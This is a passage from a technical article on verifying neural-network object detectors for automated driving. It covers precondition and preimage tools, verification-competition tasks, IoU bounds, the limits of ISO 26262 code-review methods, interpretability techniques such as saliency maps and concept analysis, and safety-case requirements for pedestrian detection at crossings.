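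Ahmed and colleagues count how often new data fall outside the ranges, compare the counts with a threshold from validation data, and label each of the model's predictions as correct, incorrect or uncertain. They do not use the ranges as a guarantee. They tested this method on 29 fully connected networks with 23 to 2,949 neurons. The inputs were tables of 8 to 28 numbers describing, for example, diabetes patients or bank customers. They report that, for the more accurate models, DeepInfer labelled 98 per cent of the correct predictions as correct.

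DeepInfer's results vary widely between models. For one diabetes model, no data fell outside the ranges, so DeepInfer accepted all 153 predictions, including 54 that were wrong. One credit model was right in 198 of 200 cases, but DeepInfer rejected 126 of those correct predictions.

An exact calculation would not have solved this problem. The exact precondition for "the output is at least 0.95" is true of a patient's data precisely when the model outputs at least 0.95. Running the model is enough to check that, and the model may still be wrong about the patient.

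DeepInfer does not process images. Ahmed and colleagues suggest first extracting features from an image and then inferring preconditions for the classifier that uses them. The preconditions would then be ranges for the extracted features, and someone would still have to work out which images produce features within those ranges.

### Bounds that a computer can prove

Most verification tools take a set of inputs and check whether the postcondition holds for all of them. If it does, the set is a sufficient precondition, though usually a very small part of the weakest one. For example, a proof of local robustness gives a sufficient precondition that covers one image and its closest neighbours.

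The simplest technique is to calculate with ranges. Suppose x1 in the two-unit network lies between 1.6 and 1.8, and x2 between 0.1 and 0.3. Then x1 − x2 lies between 1.3 and 1.7, the first unit outputs a value in that range, and the second outputs zero. So y is at least 1.3, which proves the postcondition for every point in this small rectangle.

Ranges don't capture how the units depend on each other. If both inputs can be anything from 0 to 1, so can each unit's output, and the calculation gives y an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never on together. Better tools bound each unit by linear functions of the inputs. If the bounds are still too loose, the tools split the problem into cases, such as one where a unit is on and one where it is off. The tool α,β-CROWN combines both techniques and runs them on graphics processors.

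Linear bounds can also approximate a preimage from inside and outside, as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) explains. The postcondition must hold wherever a lower bound on the output is high enough, so those inputs give a sufficient condition. It must fail wherever an upper bound is too low, and excluding only those inputs gives a necessary condition.

If both inputs of the two-unit network lie between 0 and 2, the output y is always at least x1 − x2, so x1 − x2 ≥ 1 is a sufficient condition that covers one of the two regions. The tightest linear upper bounds on the two units add up to the constant 2, so the upper bound on y excludes no inputs. If the program splits the square of possible inputs along the line x1 = x2, one unit is off in each half and the other is linear. Both bounds are then exact, and the two halves together give the full weakest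 precondition. A larger network needs many more splits, and a program may have to stop long before its bounds are exact.

*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses this approach to compute sufficient conditions. Its algorithm describes part of the preimage as non-overlapping *polytopes*, regions bounded by linear inequalities. It can stop at any time and return the regions found so far. In one application, an attacker can change a small patch of a given image, and the condition describes settings of the patch that are harmless. A successor, *PREMAP* (2024), also computes necessary conditions. It restricts the inputs to a bounded region before it starts, so for a photograph the result describes variations of that photograph, not pedestrians in general.

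*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha et al., 2023) computes necessary conditions with a method called INVPROP. In one test, a network controlled a moving object, and INVPROP worked backwards from an obstacle for up to ten steps to find a region containing every state from which the object could hit it. An over-approximation is appropriate because an object starting outside the region is certain to avoid the obstacle. INVPROP's region was 1.46 times as large as the true one and took 18 seconds to compute, while an earlier method's was about 4,000 times as large and took 43 seconds.

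Kotha and colleagues report that INVPROP also works for networks with 167,000 neurons and for inputs with 8,112 values, as many as in a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels. But each of its over-approximations is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In the two-unit network, with inputs between 0 and 2, the two parts of the preimage have a combined area of 1. The smallest convex region that contains both has an area of 3 and includes the point (1, 1), where the contrast is zero.

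An engineer can turn a necessary condition into a sufficient one by negating the postcondition. If every image in which the detector misses a given pedestrian lies inside some region, the detector finds that pedestrian in every image outside that region. This is useful only if the region leaves out most images of interest.

RF-ProVe, a method by Marzari and colleagues, gives up proof in order to scale. It trains an ensemble of decision trees on sampled inputs, uses the trees to propose regions where the postcondition holds, and refines the regions with further samples. It provides a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, only a limited share of a region violates the postcondition. The result is therefore not strictly sufficient or necessary, and the rare violations it permits could be the dangerous ones.

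### PreBoxes

A region bounded by many inequalities is hard to read, so *Synthesizing Boxes Preconditions for Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and Chen, 2024) restricts preconditions to boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit for each input. The paper's tool, PreBoxes, generates candidate boxes and then checks them with a verifier.

1. It adds layers to the network that combine the outputs into one number, which is positive if the postcondition holds and negative if it does not.
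2. It divides the range of possible inputs into small boxes and runs the network on sample points along the edges of each one. If any point violates the postcondition, it discards the box for the time being.
3. It merges neighbouring boxes that remain into larger ones.
4. It passes these to α,β-CROWN and keeps only the boxes for which the verifier proves the postcondition.
5. It can then divide promising boxes that failed the check and repeat the process.

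The resulting condition is sufficient because a proof supports every box. How close it comes to the weakest precondition depends on the shape of the preimage. In the two-unit network, the preimage consists of two triangles when the inputs lie between 0 and 2. The largest box in each triangle covers half of it. Adding the largest box that fits in each of the two remaining corners raises the share to 75 per cent, and filling the corners left after that raises it to 87.5 per cent. This takes 14 boxes across the two triangles, although two inequalities would describe the preimage exactly.

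Liu and colleagues tested networks with up to 2,048 neurons, and none of the networks processed images. For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, they allowed an hour per requirement and covered between 0.8 and 46.9 per cent of the exact precondition, depending on the requirement and the network. They measured these shares by sampling. For one version of a network that estimates how many entries a database query will return, the share fell from 70 per cent with four variable inputs to 55 per cent with six, while the time rose from two and a half minutes to half an hour.

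Liu and colleagues also compared PreBoxes with the method of Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska on a network that balances a pole on a cart. In a small range of inputs, the older method covered about 75 per cent of the precondition for each of two requirements, while PreBoxes covered 60 and 34 per cent in about the same time. When they made the range about 400,000 times as large, the older method found nothing before it ran out of time. PreBoxes covered about 80 per cent, in 21 seconds for one requirement and 16 for the other.

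Neither result is much evidence about networks that take images as input. With six inputs, PreBoxes began by dividing each input's range into five parts, which gives 15,625 boxes. Doing the same for the 6.2 million values of a camera image would give about 10 to the power 4.3 million boxes. Liu and colleagues describe the number of dimensions as an unsolved limitation.

### Object detectors in the verification competition

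The annual competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the detectors that verification tools work on. Each task consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores nothing if it runs out of time. In 2026, α,β-CROWN came first. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University had written in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second.

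One group of 72 tasks uses a version of the detector YOLOv2. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the part of the network that extracts image features is much smaller than in the original, and the images are 52 by 52 pixels. The postcondition requires at least one box to still predict the same object after a small change to the image. It allows additional boxes, so a detector that also reported pedestrians on an empty road could satisfy it.

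An image from the full-size camera has 767 times as many values. Reducing it to a height of 52 pixels would shrink a 100-pixel-tall pedestrian to about 5 pixels.

In two other groups of tasks, the designers make larger inputs manageable by letting only a few numbers vary. In one, named after a dataset and the YOLO family of detectors, the networks have about 100,000 parameters but only two numbers can vary. In the other, a network with up to 68 million parameters generates a camera image of a vehicle and then evaluates it. One of its five variable inputs is the distance to the vehicle, so an engineer can state the condition in terms of distance rather than pixels.

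The network with the largest input, from Collins Aerospace, has 1.8 million parameters and takes 1.2 million input values, about as many as in a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. It had only six tasks, with a combined time limit of six hours. Tasks are listed because somebody wants a proof and tools may attempt it, whether or not any tool has found one.

The competition's new specification format allows requirements that involve more than one network, which makes it easier to compare a detector with a separately trained specification network. Ladner and colleagues also tightened the rules for counterexamples because of rounding, which also affects proofs. Many tools model a network with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every calculation. An input very close to the precondition's boundary may therefore satisfy the postcondition in one implementation of the network and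 violate it in another. A proof for a car would have to apply to the arithmetic of that car's processor.

### Proofs about boxes

Most of the competition's image tasks are classification tasks, where the network outputs a score for each class. A detector also has to place its boxes correctly, and verifying that requires a bound on IoU. *VerifIoU* (2024) computes one for a network that finds a runway in an image taken during landing. The method first bounds the four coordinates of the predicted box for all small changes to the image, then computes the lowest IoU that these bounds allow.

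The second step is harder than it looks because moving one edge of a box can either raise or lower the IoU. Suppose the label for a pedestrian is 40 by 100 pixels, and each edge of the predicted box lies within 2 pixels of the label's edge. A program could bound each part of the formula separately. The overlap is at least 36 × 96 = 3,456 pixels, and the predicted box covers at most 44 × 104 = 4,576. Together the two boxes cover at most 4,000 + 4,576 − 3,456 = 5,120 pixels, so the IoU is at least 3,456 / 5,120, or 0.675. But this combines the smallest possible overlap with the largest possible box, which cannot occur together. The true minimum is 0.864, for a box that is 2 pixels too small on every side. With a threshold of 0.7, only the exact bound proves the requirement. *VerifIoU* compares both approaches and reports better results with the exact bound.

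This proof covers a single box. *VerifIoU* leaves detectors such as YOLO, and the code that removes duplicate boxes, to future work. That code can change its output abruptly. If two boxes have scores of 0.81 and 0.80, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order and so change which one the code deletes.

*ROSAR* gives a formal requirement for YOLOX that leaves out the position of the bounding box. A small change to the image violates the requirement if the box's score falls below a threshold or its class changes, so a box that moved to the wrong place but kept its score and class would still be acceptable. *ROSAR* considers it infeasible in most cases to prove that a detector meets the requirement, so it recommends *adversarial attacks*, which search for a harmful change without examining every possibility. A successful attack proves that the detector violates the requirement, but a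 failed one doesn't prove that the detector meets it.

*COMMIT* (2024) also uses statistics instead of proof to obtain lower bounds on IoU for detectors that combine several sensors. It runs the detector on many randomly altered copies of the input and uses the median box. The variation among the results gives a lower bound on the IoU that holds with a chosen level of confidence. The bound applies to this median box, so a car that ran the detector only once per frame would not have the guarantee.

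### Starting from camera positions

The input sets in most of these proofs surround one existing image. In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues instead start from a small region of space and consider every image a camera could record from inside it. For each pixel, their tool computes the range of colours that can appear there. It passes these ranges to α,β-CROWN, which determines the directions in which the network might steer. The tool then calculates where the vehicle could be a moment later.

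The ranges also include combinations of colours that no camera position would produce, so a collision the tool finds may not be real. The tool therefore traces the possible collision back to the positions it would have to come from, divides that region into smaller parts and checks them again. This calculation runs backward, like Dijkstra's, but it gives a condition on the vehicle's position instead of the pixels.

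Habeeb and colleagues tested a new tool on a quadcopter whose network has six layers, takes images of 49 by 49 pixels and chooses among three directions. An earlier tool needed more than nine hours to find 22 regions where the camera records identical images in an artificial scene with buildings. The new tool proved the flight safe in 48 minutes. In its largest scene, with 95,850 edges, it needed about 76 hours for a flight of 10.5 metres. In five further runs, all over a distance of 25.5 metres, it had found neither a proof nor a collision after 20 hours.

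These are complete proofs about images, with an input condition in metres that is easy to understand. They depend on an artificial scene where only the vehicle moves, and on a camera that always points in the same direction. The network also does not detect objects, so the proofs do not need a definition of a pedestrian. The vehicle must reach its target without touching any surface in the scene, and the tool already has the positions of those surfaces.

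### If the exact answer were available

Suppose a future tool could compute, in one second, the set of all images in which a full-size detector finds a pedestrian. If the set included images of a life-size person in a bus-stop advertisement, an engineer could not tell from the calculation whether perception should report pictures of people.

The tool would still be valuable. After retraining, it could find every image on which the old and new detectors give different outputs. Developers could look at some of these images and decide which version was right, but only by their own judgement of what the images show. The tool could also completely check partial specifications, such as the requirement that a mirrored image lead to mirrored boxes.

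When a network has only a few physical inputs, the computed condition may be enough for an expert to recognise a mistake. A box from PreBoxes for ACAS Xu consists of ranges for distance, direction and speed, and an aviation engineer can judge whether a warning is appropriate within those ranges. A box for a detector would consist of 6.2 million brightness ranges.

*VerifIoU* does not settle the distance from which a runway detector's output should be stable, or the IoU threshold it should meet. A faster verifier could test any values an engineer proposed, but the right values depend on what the aircraft needs in order to land.

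## Why reading a network differs from reading code

An engineer can often find a mistake in conventional software by reading the code, without computing a weakest precondition. A reviewer traces each statement to a requirement, follows the control and data flow, checks that the tests reach every branch, and judges what a change to one line will affect. For the brake program, this takes a few minutes. A trained detector consists of a fairly short program that multiplies and adds, and a table of tens of millions of weights. The reviewer can review the program like any other code, but what the detector recognises depends on the table.

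### Tracing weights to requirements

In the brake program, the line "need := stop + v" implements the words "the distance covered in one second plus the braking distance". If the programmer forgets v, the reviewer notices that part of the requirement has no code. If a line matches no requirement, the reviewer can ask the programmer what it is for.

Suppose the detector's table contains the weight 0.0173 in the thirtieth layer. The reviewer can read this number, find where the program uses it, and repeat the computation for any image. But no requirement refers to this weight, and nobody chose it, so there is no one to ask why it has that value. Reading 20 million weights at one second each would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and the reviewer would still have no grounds for calling any one of them wrong.

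Even in a tiny network, a weight on its own has no fixed meaning. The network that computes the contrast between two pixels has six weights, and its first line is h1 := max(0, x1 − x2). If an engineer triples both weights in this line and divides h1 by three in the last line, the output stays the same for every input. So whether the first weight should be 1 or 3 depends on a weight in the last line. A reviewer can consider all six weights together and see what they compute. Nobody knows how to divide a detector's weights into groups small enough to review this way, each with a purpose that an engineer could write as a requirement.

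The difficulty of reading a network is separate from the missing specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) point out in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that if a pedestrian classifier were readable, a reviewer could find bad logic in it without a written specification, because everyone is an expert on recognising pedestrians.

### Control flow and data flow

Control-flow analysis examines which statements run under which conditions, and can reveal a brake command that the program never reaches. Data-flow analysis follows each value from assignment to use, and can reveal a variable that the program reads before setting it.

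An engineer can draw control-flow and data-flow diagrams for a detector, but they show little about what it recognises. Every image passes through the same layers in the same order. Before the code that filters the bounding boxes runs, the only decisions are typically those in the ReLU units. The data-flow diagram is the same before training as after it, even though the untrained detector has random weights and cannot find anything.

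Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe a neural network's layers and their connections as a generic execution layer, because training implements the required function. In conventional software, the architecture divides the work between components with different purposes, which reviewers can examine one by one. Researchers may be able to identify parts with distinct functions inside a trained network, but Salay and colleagues warn that retraining on slightly different data can change this structure arbitrarily.

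### Neuron coverage as a substitute for branch coverage

ISO 26262 calls for developers to measure how much of the code their tests reach. Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that they produce. A stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome on its own. Two tests achieve full branch coverage of the brake program, one in which the car brakes and one in which it does not.

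Statement coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a detector has been tested, because a single street scene can run nearly every statement in its code. Salay and Czarnecki mention two proposed replacements: an adapted version of MC/DC, and *neuron coverage*, which comes from a 2017 testing tool called DeepXplore. Neuron coverage is the share of units that at least one test switches on, or raises above some threshold.

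In the contrast network, the inputs (5, 0) and (0, 5) each switch on a different one of the two units, so these two tests give 100 per cent neuron coverage. Suppose training has produced the faulty last line y := h1 + 0.5 × h2. The outputs are then 5 and 2.5, which both satisfy the postcondition y ≥ 1, so the tests pass. But for the input (0, 1.5) the output is 0.75, and the network misses a visible edge.

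Branch coverage can miss a wrong number in the same way. However, a branch that no test reaches has a condition, such as "if the car is reversing", which an engineer can read and turn into a test. A unit that no test switches on has only a weighted sum, from which the engineer cannot tell what kind of street scene is missing. High coverage can also be misleading, because a test set without any wheelchair users might still switch on every unit. Bicycle wheels and people sitting on benches might activate the units that respond to a wheelchair user. Neuron coverage also measures each unit separately, so it does not cover combinations of units, whose number grows exponentially with the number of units.

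Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested neuron coverage experimentally in their 2020 paper *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* When they generated test inputs to increase coverage, they detected fewer defects, the images looked less natural, and the outputs were more one-sided. Salay and Czarnecki address part of this problem by requiring tests added for coverage to meet the dataset's requirements too. This excludes meaningless images, but developers still don't know which realistic ones to look for.

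### The effect of a local change

If a new model of car can brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 6, the programmer changes the 12 in the brake program to 16. The reviewer can see that this affects only the braking distance and the values computed from it. At 20 metres per second, the car brakes at 45 metres instead of about 53. Software that does not use these values needs no new review.

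If a detector misses people on electric scooters, its developers have no line of code about scooters to correct. Instead, they add labelled images of scooter riders and continue training, which may change every weight. They could also edit a single weight by hand, but if the first layer applies that weight at every pixel position, the detector uses it about two million times in each full-size image, whether or not the image shows a scooter.

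In standard software, a programmer can add a separate routine for a special case without disturbing the others. Schwalbe's doctoral thesis on safety evidence for neural networks, *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods* (2022), contrasts this with retraining a network, where developers can hardly control the effect on unrelated images. Schwalbe concludes that each retraining step would require a full verification. Salay and colleagues add that training may produce a different network even from the same data. Two such networks can behave alike although their weights are far apart, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Developers can run the old and new detectors on the same test images, but this comparison only covers those images.

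### How many ISO 26262 methods carry over

Salay and colleagues went through the software part of ISO 26262 and judged its techniques one by one. They counted 75, of which 34 apply to individual software units. They assumed that programmers still write the overall architecture and that only some units are trained. They then sorted the 34 techniques into three groups:

| Judgement | Example |
|---|---|
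| Usable as it is | Injecting faults, for instance by breaking links in the network or changing weights at random |
| Usable after adaptation | Walk-through, in which people go through the implementation step by step |
| Not applicable | The rule against using one variable name for several purposes |

Roughly 14 of the 34 techniques (about 40 per cent) were not applicable. The standard recommends techniques according to the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Most of the highly recommended techniques that apply unchanged are for the lower levels, so they are less relevant to a function such as emergency braking.

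The later paper *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) gives a more favourable figure, with 70 per cent of the highly recommended unit-level techniques usable directly or after adaptation. The original paper found 40 per cent not applicable, which would leave about 60 per cent. Radlak and colleagues also note that the analysis does not cover how well the techniques deal with the new kinds of failure. For example, a developer can inject faults into a network without learning why it misses a pedestrian when all its weights are intact.

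Salay and Czarnecki's longer study counts 83 methods in the same edition of the standard. That is eight more than the first study, probably because the first study left out the eight topics for coding guidelines. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the methods would remain usable in two situations, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones and averaging over the four risk levels. *Verification* here means checking a design or implementation against its specification by review or analysis, while *testing* means running the implementation.

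| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

The second row shows the effect of an unreadable implementation alone. It removes about three quarters of verification but hardly affects testing, since a tester can compare outputs with a specification without understanding the implementation. A pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation, and Salay and Czarnecki do not score this case. A method that fails under either problem also fails under both, so at most 26 per cent of verification and 52 per cent of testing can remain.

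These percentages depend on judgements about individual methods. Salay and Czarnecki consider walk-throughs and inspections possible only if the model is interpretable, because people carry them out, and formal verification possible if the developers have a partial specification to prove. Requirements-based tests can likewise cover only what the partial specification covers. Control-flow and data-flow analysis are specific to code, but engineers may be able to extract something similar from a trained model, such as the branches of a decision tree.

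### What the two studies recommend

Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard specify the purpose of techniques instead of their details. For example, the rule about variable names is meant to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. The standard could require accepted techniques for increasing clarity without specifying which ones suit a network. They also recommend limiting machine learning to individual components and not encouraging end-to-end driving networks, because these lack the stable hierarchy of components that the standard assumes.

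Salay and Czarnecki want developers to decide first whether a safety requirement needs machine learning, and to use conventional code if it can acceptably meet the requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" needs a trained network. But "detect obstacles within 10 metres" is enough to avoid a collision, and a programmed function could do that using radar or laser sensors.

Where developers do need machine learning, Salay and Czarnecki want them to choose the most interpretable model type that can do the job, and to justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. They also propose that developers analyse why a test passed or failed. A detector might find a pedestrian in a test image only because it has learned to associate zebra crossings with people, and would then miss someone crossing elsewhere. The proposal is sensible, but this analysis requires some of the interpretability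 that neural networks lack.

Both studies used the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The second edition appeared in December 2018 and extended the standard from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles. The counts and percentages would have to be calculated again for that edition, but the argument behind them still applies. Schwalbe used the 2018 edition and still lists manual inspection, walk-throughs and tests derived from requirements, boundary values and equivalence classes among its methods. (Newer standards deal with AI in vehicles separately.)

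Schwalbe concludes that many of the methods still apply to neural networks but become less effective. With equivalence classes, for example, a tester divides the inputs into groups that the software should treat alike and tests one or two members of each. This works if the result for one member holds for the rest of the group. In a neural network, a change too small for a person to notice may alter the output, and the tester may not know which properties of the image influence the output.

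### Workshops with Swedish automotive experts

Practitioners raised similar problems in six workshops that Borg, Englund and colleagues held with industry partners in a Swedish research project, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo (*Safely Entering the Deep*, 2018). Participants discussed how to build and check safety-critical systems that use neural networks, with a camera-based animal detector as a common example. The workshops took place before the second edition of ISO 26262 came out.

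Borg and colleagues report that the workshops supported the view that the standard does not fit such systems. The discussions produced several open questions:

- Is a neural network a single software unit or a larger component?
- Can developers treat misclassifications like hardware failures, for which the standard sets target values?
- The participants understood the standard to require complete test coverage. What would that mean for a neural network, and how much coverage is enough?
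- Which measure of accuracy should the requirements use?

The standard treats hardware and software errors differently. As Salay and Czarnecki explain, it allows a very low rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them. For software, it treats every failed test as serious at every risk level, because developers can in principle remove any error they know about. A detector with frozen weights fits neither category well. If it misses an animal in an image, it will miss that animal every time it processes the image, just as a software bug recurs on the same input. But its developers cannot simply remove the error, and the images the car records on the road depend partly on chance. A failure rate is therefore meaningful for a detector, though its failures have a different cause from those of a worn-out chip.

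In 2017, Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 practitioners, mostly from Europe. Twenty-nine said their organisations saw the verification and validation of machine learning as particularly difficult, and only 10 considered their organisations well prepared for it. Participants were recruited through the project's contacts and LinkedIn groups, and none considered themselves an expert in machine learning. Their answers are therefore better evidence of what worried people in the industry than of what is technically possible.

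Borg and colleagues thought closing the gap would probably require new standards rather than small updates to ISO 26262. They also favoured safety measures around the network, such as monitoring its input, over techniques that examine its internals.

### Saliency maps

Interpretability researchers try to give reviewers something they can read. The most familiar result is the *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced the network's output. A simple version calculates how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the output. Borg and colleagues mention such a tool, by Bojarski and others, for a network that computes a steering angle from camera images.

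A saliency map that highlights the pedestrian looks convincing because it matches what a person would point to, but this does not prove that the detector used those pixels. Salay and Czarnecki distinguish explanations, which describe how the network actually reached its output, from justifications, which resemble what a person would say. In their view, only explanations can support a safety argument.

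A simple map can fail on the contrast network. If both pixels have the value 0.5, both units receive zero. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to zero, so the map marks neither pixel as relevant, even though changing either one would change the output.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test of faithfulness in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output, and recomputed the maps. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a great deal. For some methods it did, but the popular guided backpropagation method still produced similar maps after they had randomised the later layers. Its maps looked plausible because they mainly traced the edges in the image.

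A method that passes this test can still be useful for finding faults. If its map shows that the detector responded to a zebra crossing and not to the person on it, developers can remove the crossing from the image and run the detector again. The second run is good evidence about that image, even if the map was inaccurate. But each map explains only one output, so a reviewer who has looked at 1,000 maps has no guarantee about the next image. A map also doesn't show which property of a region the network responded to.

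### Concept analysis of object detectors

Schwalbe's thesis uses *concept analysis* to find information inside the network about things people have names for, such as an arm or an eye. The method leaves the network unchanged and trains a small linear model on one layer's outputs to mark where the concept appears in an image. The linear model's weights form a vector that represents the concept in that layer.

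Schwalbe applied this to several full-size networks, including the detectors SSD, EfficientDet D1 and Mask R-CNN. For two versions of SSD, Schwalbe trained models for six body parts at 20 layers each and measured how well the marked areas matched the labels. The best IoU for legs was 0.28 in one version and 0.20 in the other, and for wrists it was 0.09 and 0.06. If the marked and labelled areas are equally large, an IoU of 0.28 means that about 44 per cent of the marked area is within the area labelled as legs. Some of the mismatch may come from the labels, because Schwalbe derived the outlines of body parts from points on a skeleton.

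In Mask R-CNN and two image classifiers, the vector for "arm" was most similar to the one for "hand", and the vector for "leg" to the one for "foot". Schwalbe also trained separate models for people at different distances. The vectors for near and distant people differed most but were still similar, which suggests that these networks represent a body part in much the same way at any distance.

Schwalbe's thesis also claims that concept models work better in detectors that perform better, and supports this with the two versions of SSD. This claim is harder to assess because a caption describes the version trained on real street scenes as the better detector, while the table next to it gives higher concept scores to the version trained on computer-generated scenes.

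Testing a concept model on new images shows whether a layer contains information about arms, but not whether the detector uses that information to find people. To check for use, an engineer has to examine how the output responds when the layer's values change in the direction of the concept's vector, one of the checks Schwalbe describes. Failing to find a concept is weak evidence that it is absent, because the concept model's training may have gone wrong.

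Schwalbe and two colleagues tried to produce something that a reviewer could read like code. They used the concept models to locate eyes, noses and mouths, and had a program learn logical rules that predict the network's answer from these parts and their positions. An engineer can inspect such rules and notice, for example, that they don't depend on whether the eyes are above the mouth. The researchers tested the rules' faithfulness by measuring how often they agreed with the network, and report high agreement. However, the task was to classify artificially generated images of faces, which is much simpler than detecting pedestrians in traffic. The rules also only approximate the network, so if the two agree on 99 images out of 100, a reviewer who approves the rules has learned nothing about the remaining image.

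Concept models can support a safety claim more directly as part of a monitor. Schwalbe and colleagues checked two detectors, EfficientDet D1 and Mask R-CNN, against the rule that a human body part should belong to a person. If a concept model finds a leg where the detector reports no person, the monitor raises an alarm. On a public collection of photographs, the monitor caught a substantial share of the detectors' errors. Engineers can measure how many errors such a monitor catches and how many false alarms it raises without relying on an interpretation of the weights. But the concept models depend on the detector's internal values, so if these contain no trace of a pedestrian, the monitor will probably miss the pedestrian too.

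### Features that nobody chose in advance

Concept analysis can only find concepts for which someone has supplied labelled examples. More recently, researchers have used *sparse autoencoders* to look for features without labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's values from a large set of new units, only a few of which may be active for any one image. Researchers then look at the images that activate a unit most strongly and try to name what those images have in common.

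In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Mateusz Pach and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to the vision-language model CLIP. They found that the new units were more likely than CLIP's own neurons to respond to one recognisable kind of thing, and used a large human study to check that their measure of this agreed with people's judgements. They also showed that changing the values of individual units correspondingly changed the answers of a language model that receives CLIP's output. This is stronger evidence of faithfulness than a plausible name for a unit, because it shows that the unit affects later computation.

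Engineers could apply the method used on CLIP to a pedestrian detector. Suppose they found a unit that responds to wheelchairs, and switching it off made the detector miss wheelchair users. They would have learned something they could not learn by reading the weights, and they could look for images of wheelchairs to which the unit fails to respond. They still could not claim that the detector finds every wheelchair user. They would have named the unit based only on the images they looked at, and the autoencoder rebuilds the layer's values only approximately, leaving out information that may also influence the detector's output.

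## What safety cases use when no complete specification exists

Developers still have to show that a car is safe enough to drive when they can't write a complete specification for its detector or check the detector by reading its weights. They do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The argument starts with a claim about the whole car, such as "the car stops for pedestrians", and breaks it into smaller claims until each one has its own evidence.

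For conventional code, one of the smaller claims can be that a program satisfies a formula for every input. For a detector, several weaker claims have to share the work:

- A description of the ODD states on which roads, in what weather and at what speeds the car may drive itself.
- Requirements on the dataset state which scenes the training and test images must include and how accurate their labels must be.
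- Performance requirements state how often, and by how much, the detector may be wrong.
- Runtime monitors check the images or the outputs during the drive and trigger a fallback if something looks wrong.
- Redundant sensors, such as radar, supply information that does not depend on the camera.

### Stopping at a pedestrian crossing

*Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) starts from the requirement that the car as a whole shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The ODD is UK roads by day, in variable weather. The study assumes that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, so it does not cover someone who steps off the pavement elsewhere. The car has a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second, and a neural network draws boxes around the pedestrians.

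The first step is to work out how early the detector has to be right. The researchers assume a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h per second on a damp road, and conclude that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. At that rate, it would stop in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres could allow for a 1.5-second delay before the brakes take hold, but the paper does not mention one.

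Three requirements for the detector follow:

1. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or within a metre of it.
2. It must not miss anyone in more than one frame out of five.
3. It must place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their actual position.

The second requirement allows for limited computing power, which may prevent the network from finding every object in every frame. The component that receives the boxes ignores changes that last only one frame. The third requirement is based on an assessment that 50 centimetres leaves a sufficient safety margin. Gauerhof and colleagues do not calculate this figure from the controller's behaviour, although one can do so for the braking controller that tolerates an overestimate of 2.25 metres.

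The 50 centimetres apply in every direction, but some directions are much harder than others. For the camera in the earlier examples, an adult who is 100 pixels tall at 27 metres is 54 pixels tall at 50 metres. At 50 metres, a person who moves half a metre to the side shifts by 15 pixels in the image, but the feet of a person who moves half a metre further away shift by less than half a pixel. A stereo camera can also estimate distance by comparing its two views, so the car in the study does not have to rely on the feet alone.

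The detector must also perform as required in all situations the car may encounter within the ODD. Nobody can list those situations, so this requirement brings back the specification problem. The requirements on the data are meant to make the performance requirement more concrete.

### From the detector to the data

Gauerhof and colleagues derive 14 requirements on the data, under four headings. The data must be *relevant*, with images taken from a vehicle by a camera like the car's own, in a similar position, and with crossings of the types found in the UK. They must be *complete*, with a sufficient range of weather, pedestrians, distances and partly hidden people, and include the effects of known faults, such as a scratched lens. They must also be *accurate*, and *balanced* so that no relevant group is under-represented.

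The 50-centimetre limit leads to accuracy requirements for the dataset's labels. If a label leaves out a pedestrian's arm, a detector can match the label well enough to pass the test and still be more than 50 centimetres out. Every label must therefore enclose the whole person. The first attempt at a proof about enlarged boxes lacked this assumption. A label must also be no more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that encloses the person.

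The researchers then checked JAAD, a public collection of videos of pedestrians, against these requirements. The camera's resolution and position were acceptable, but the videos came from North America and Eastern Europe and lacked some types of UK crossing. They also lacked fog, running pedestrians, people with disabilities, and umbrellas and waterproof jackets, which matter in the British climate. Most of the pedestrians were far closer than 50 metres. The researchers also found no information on how the labels were checked.

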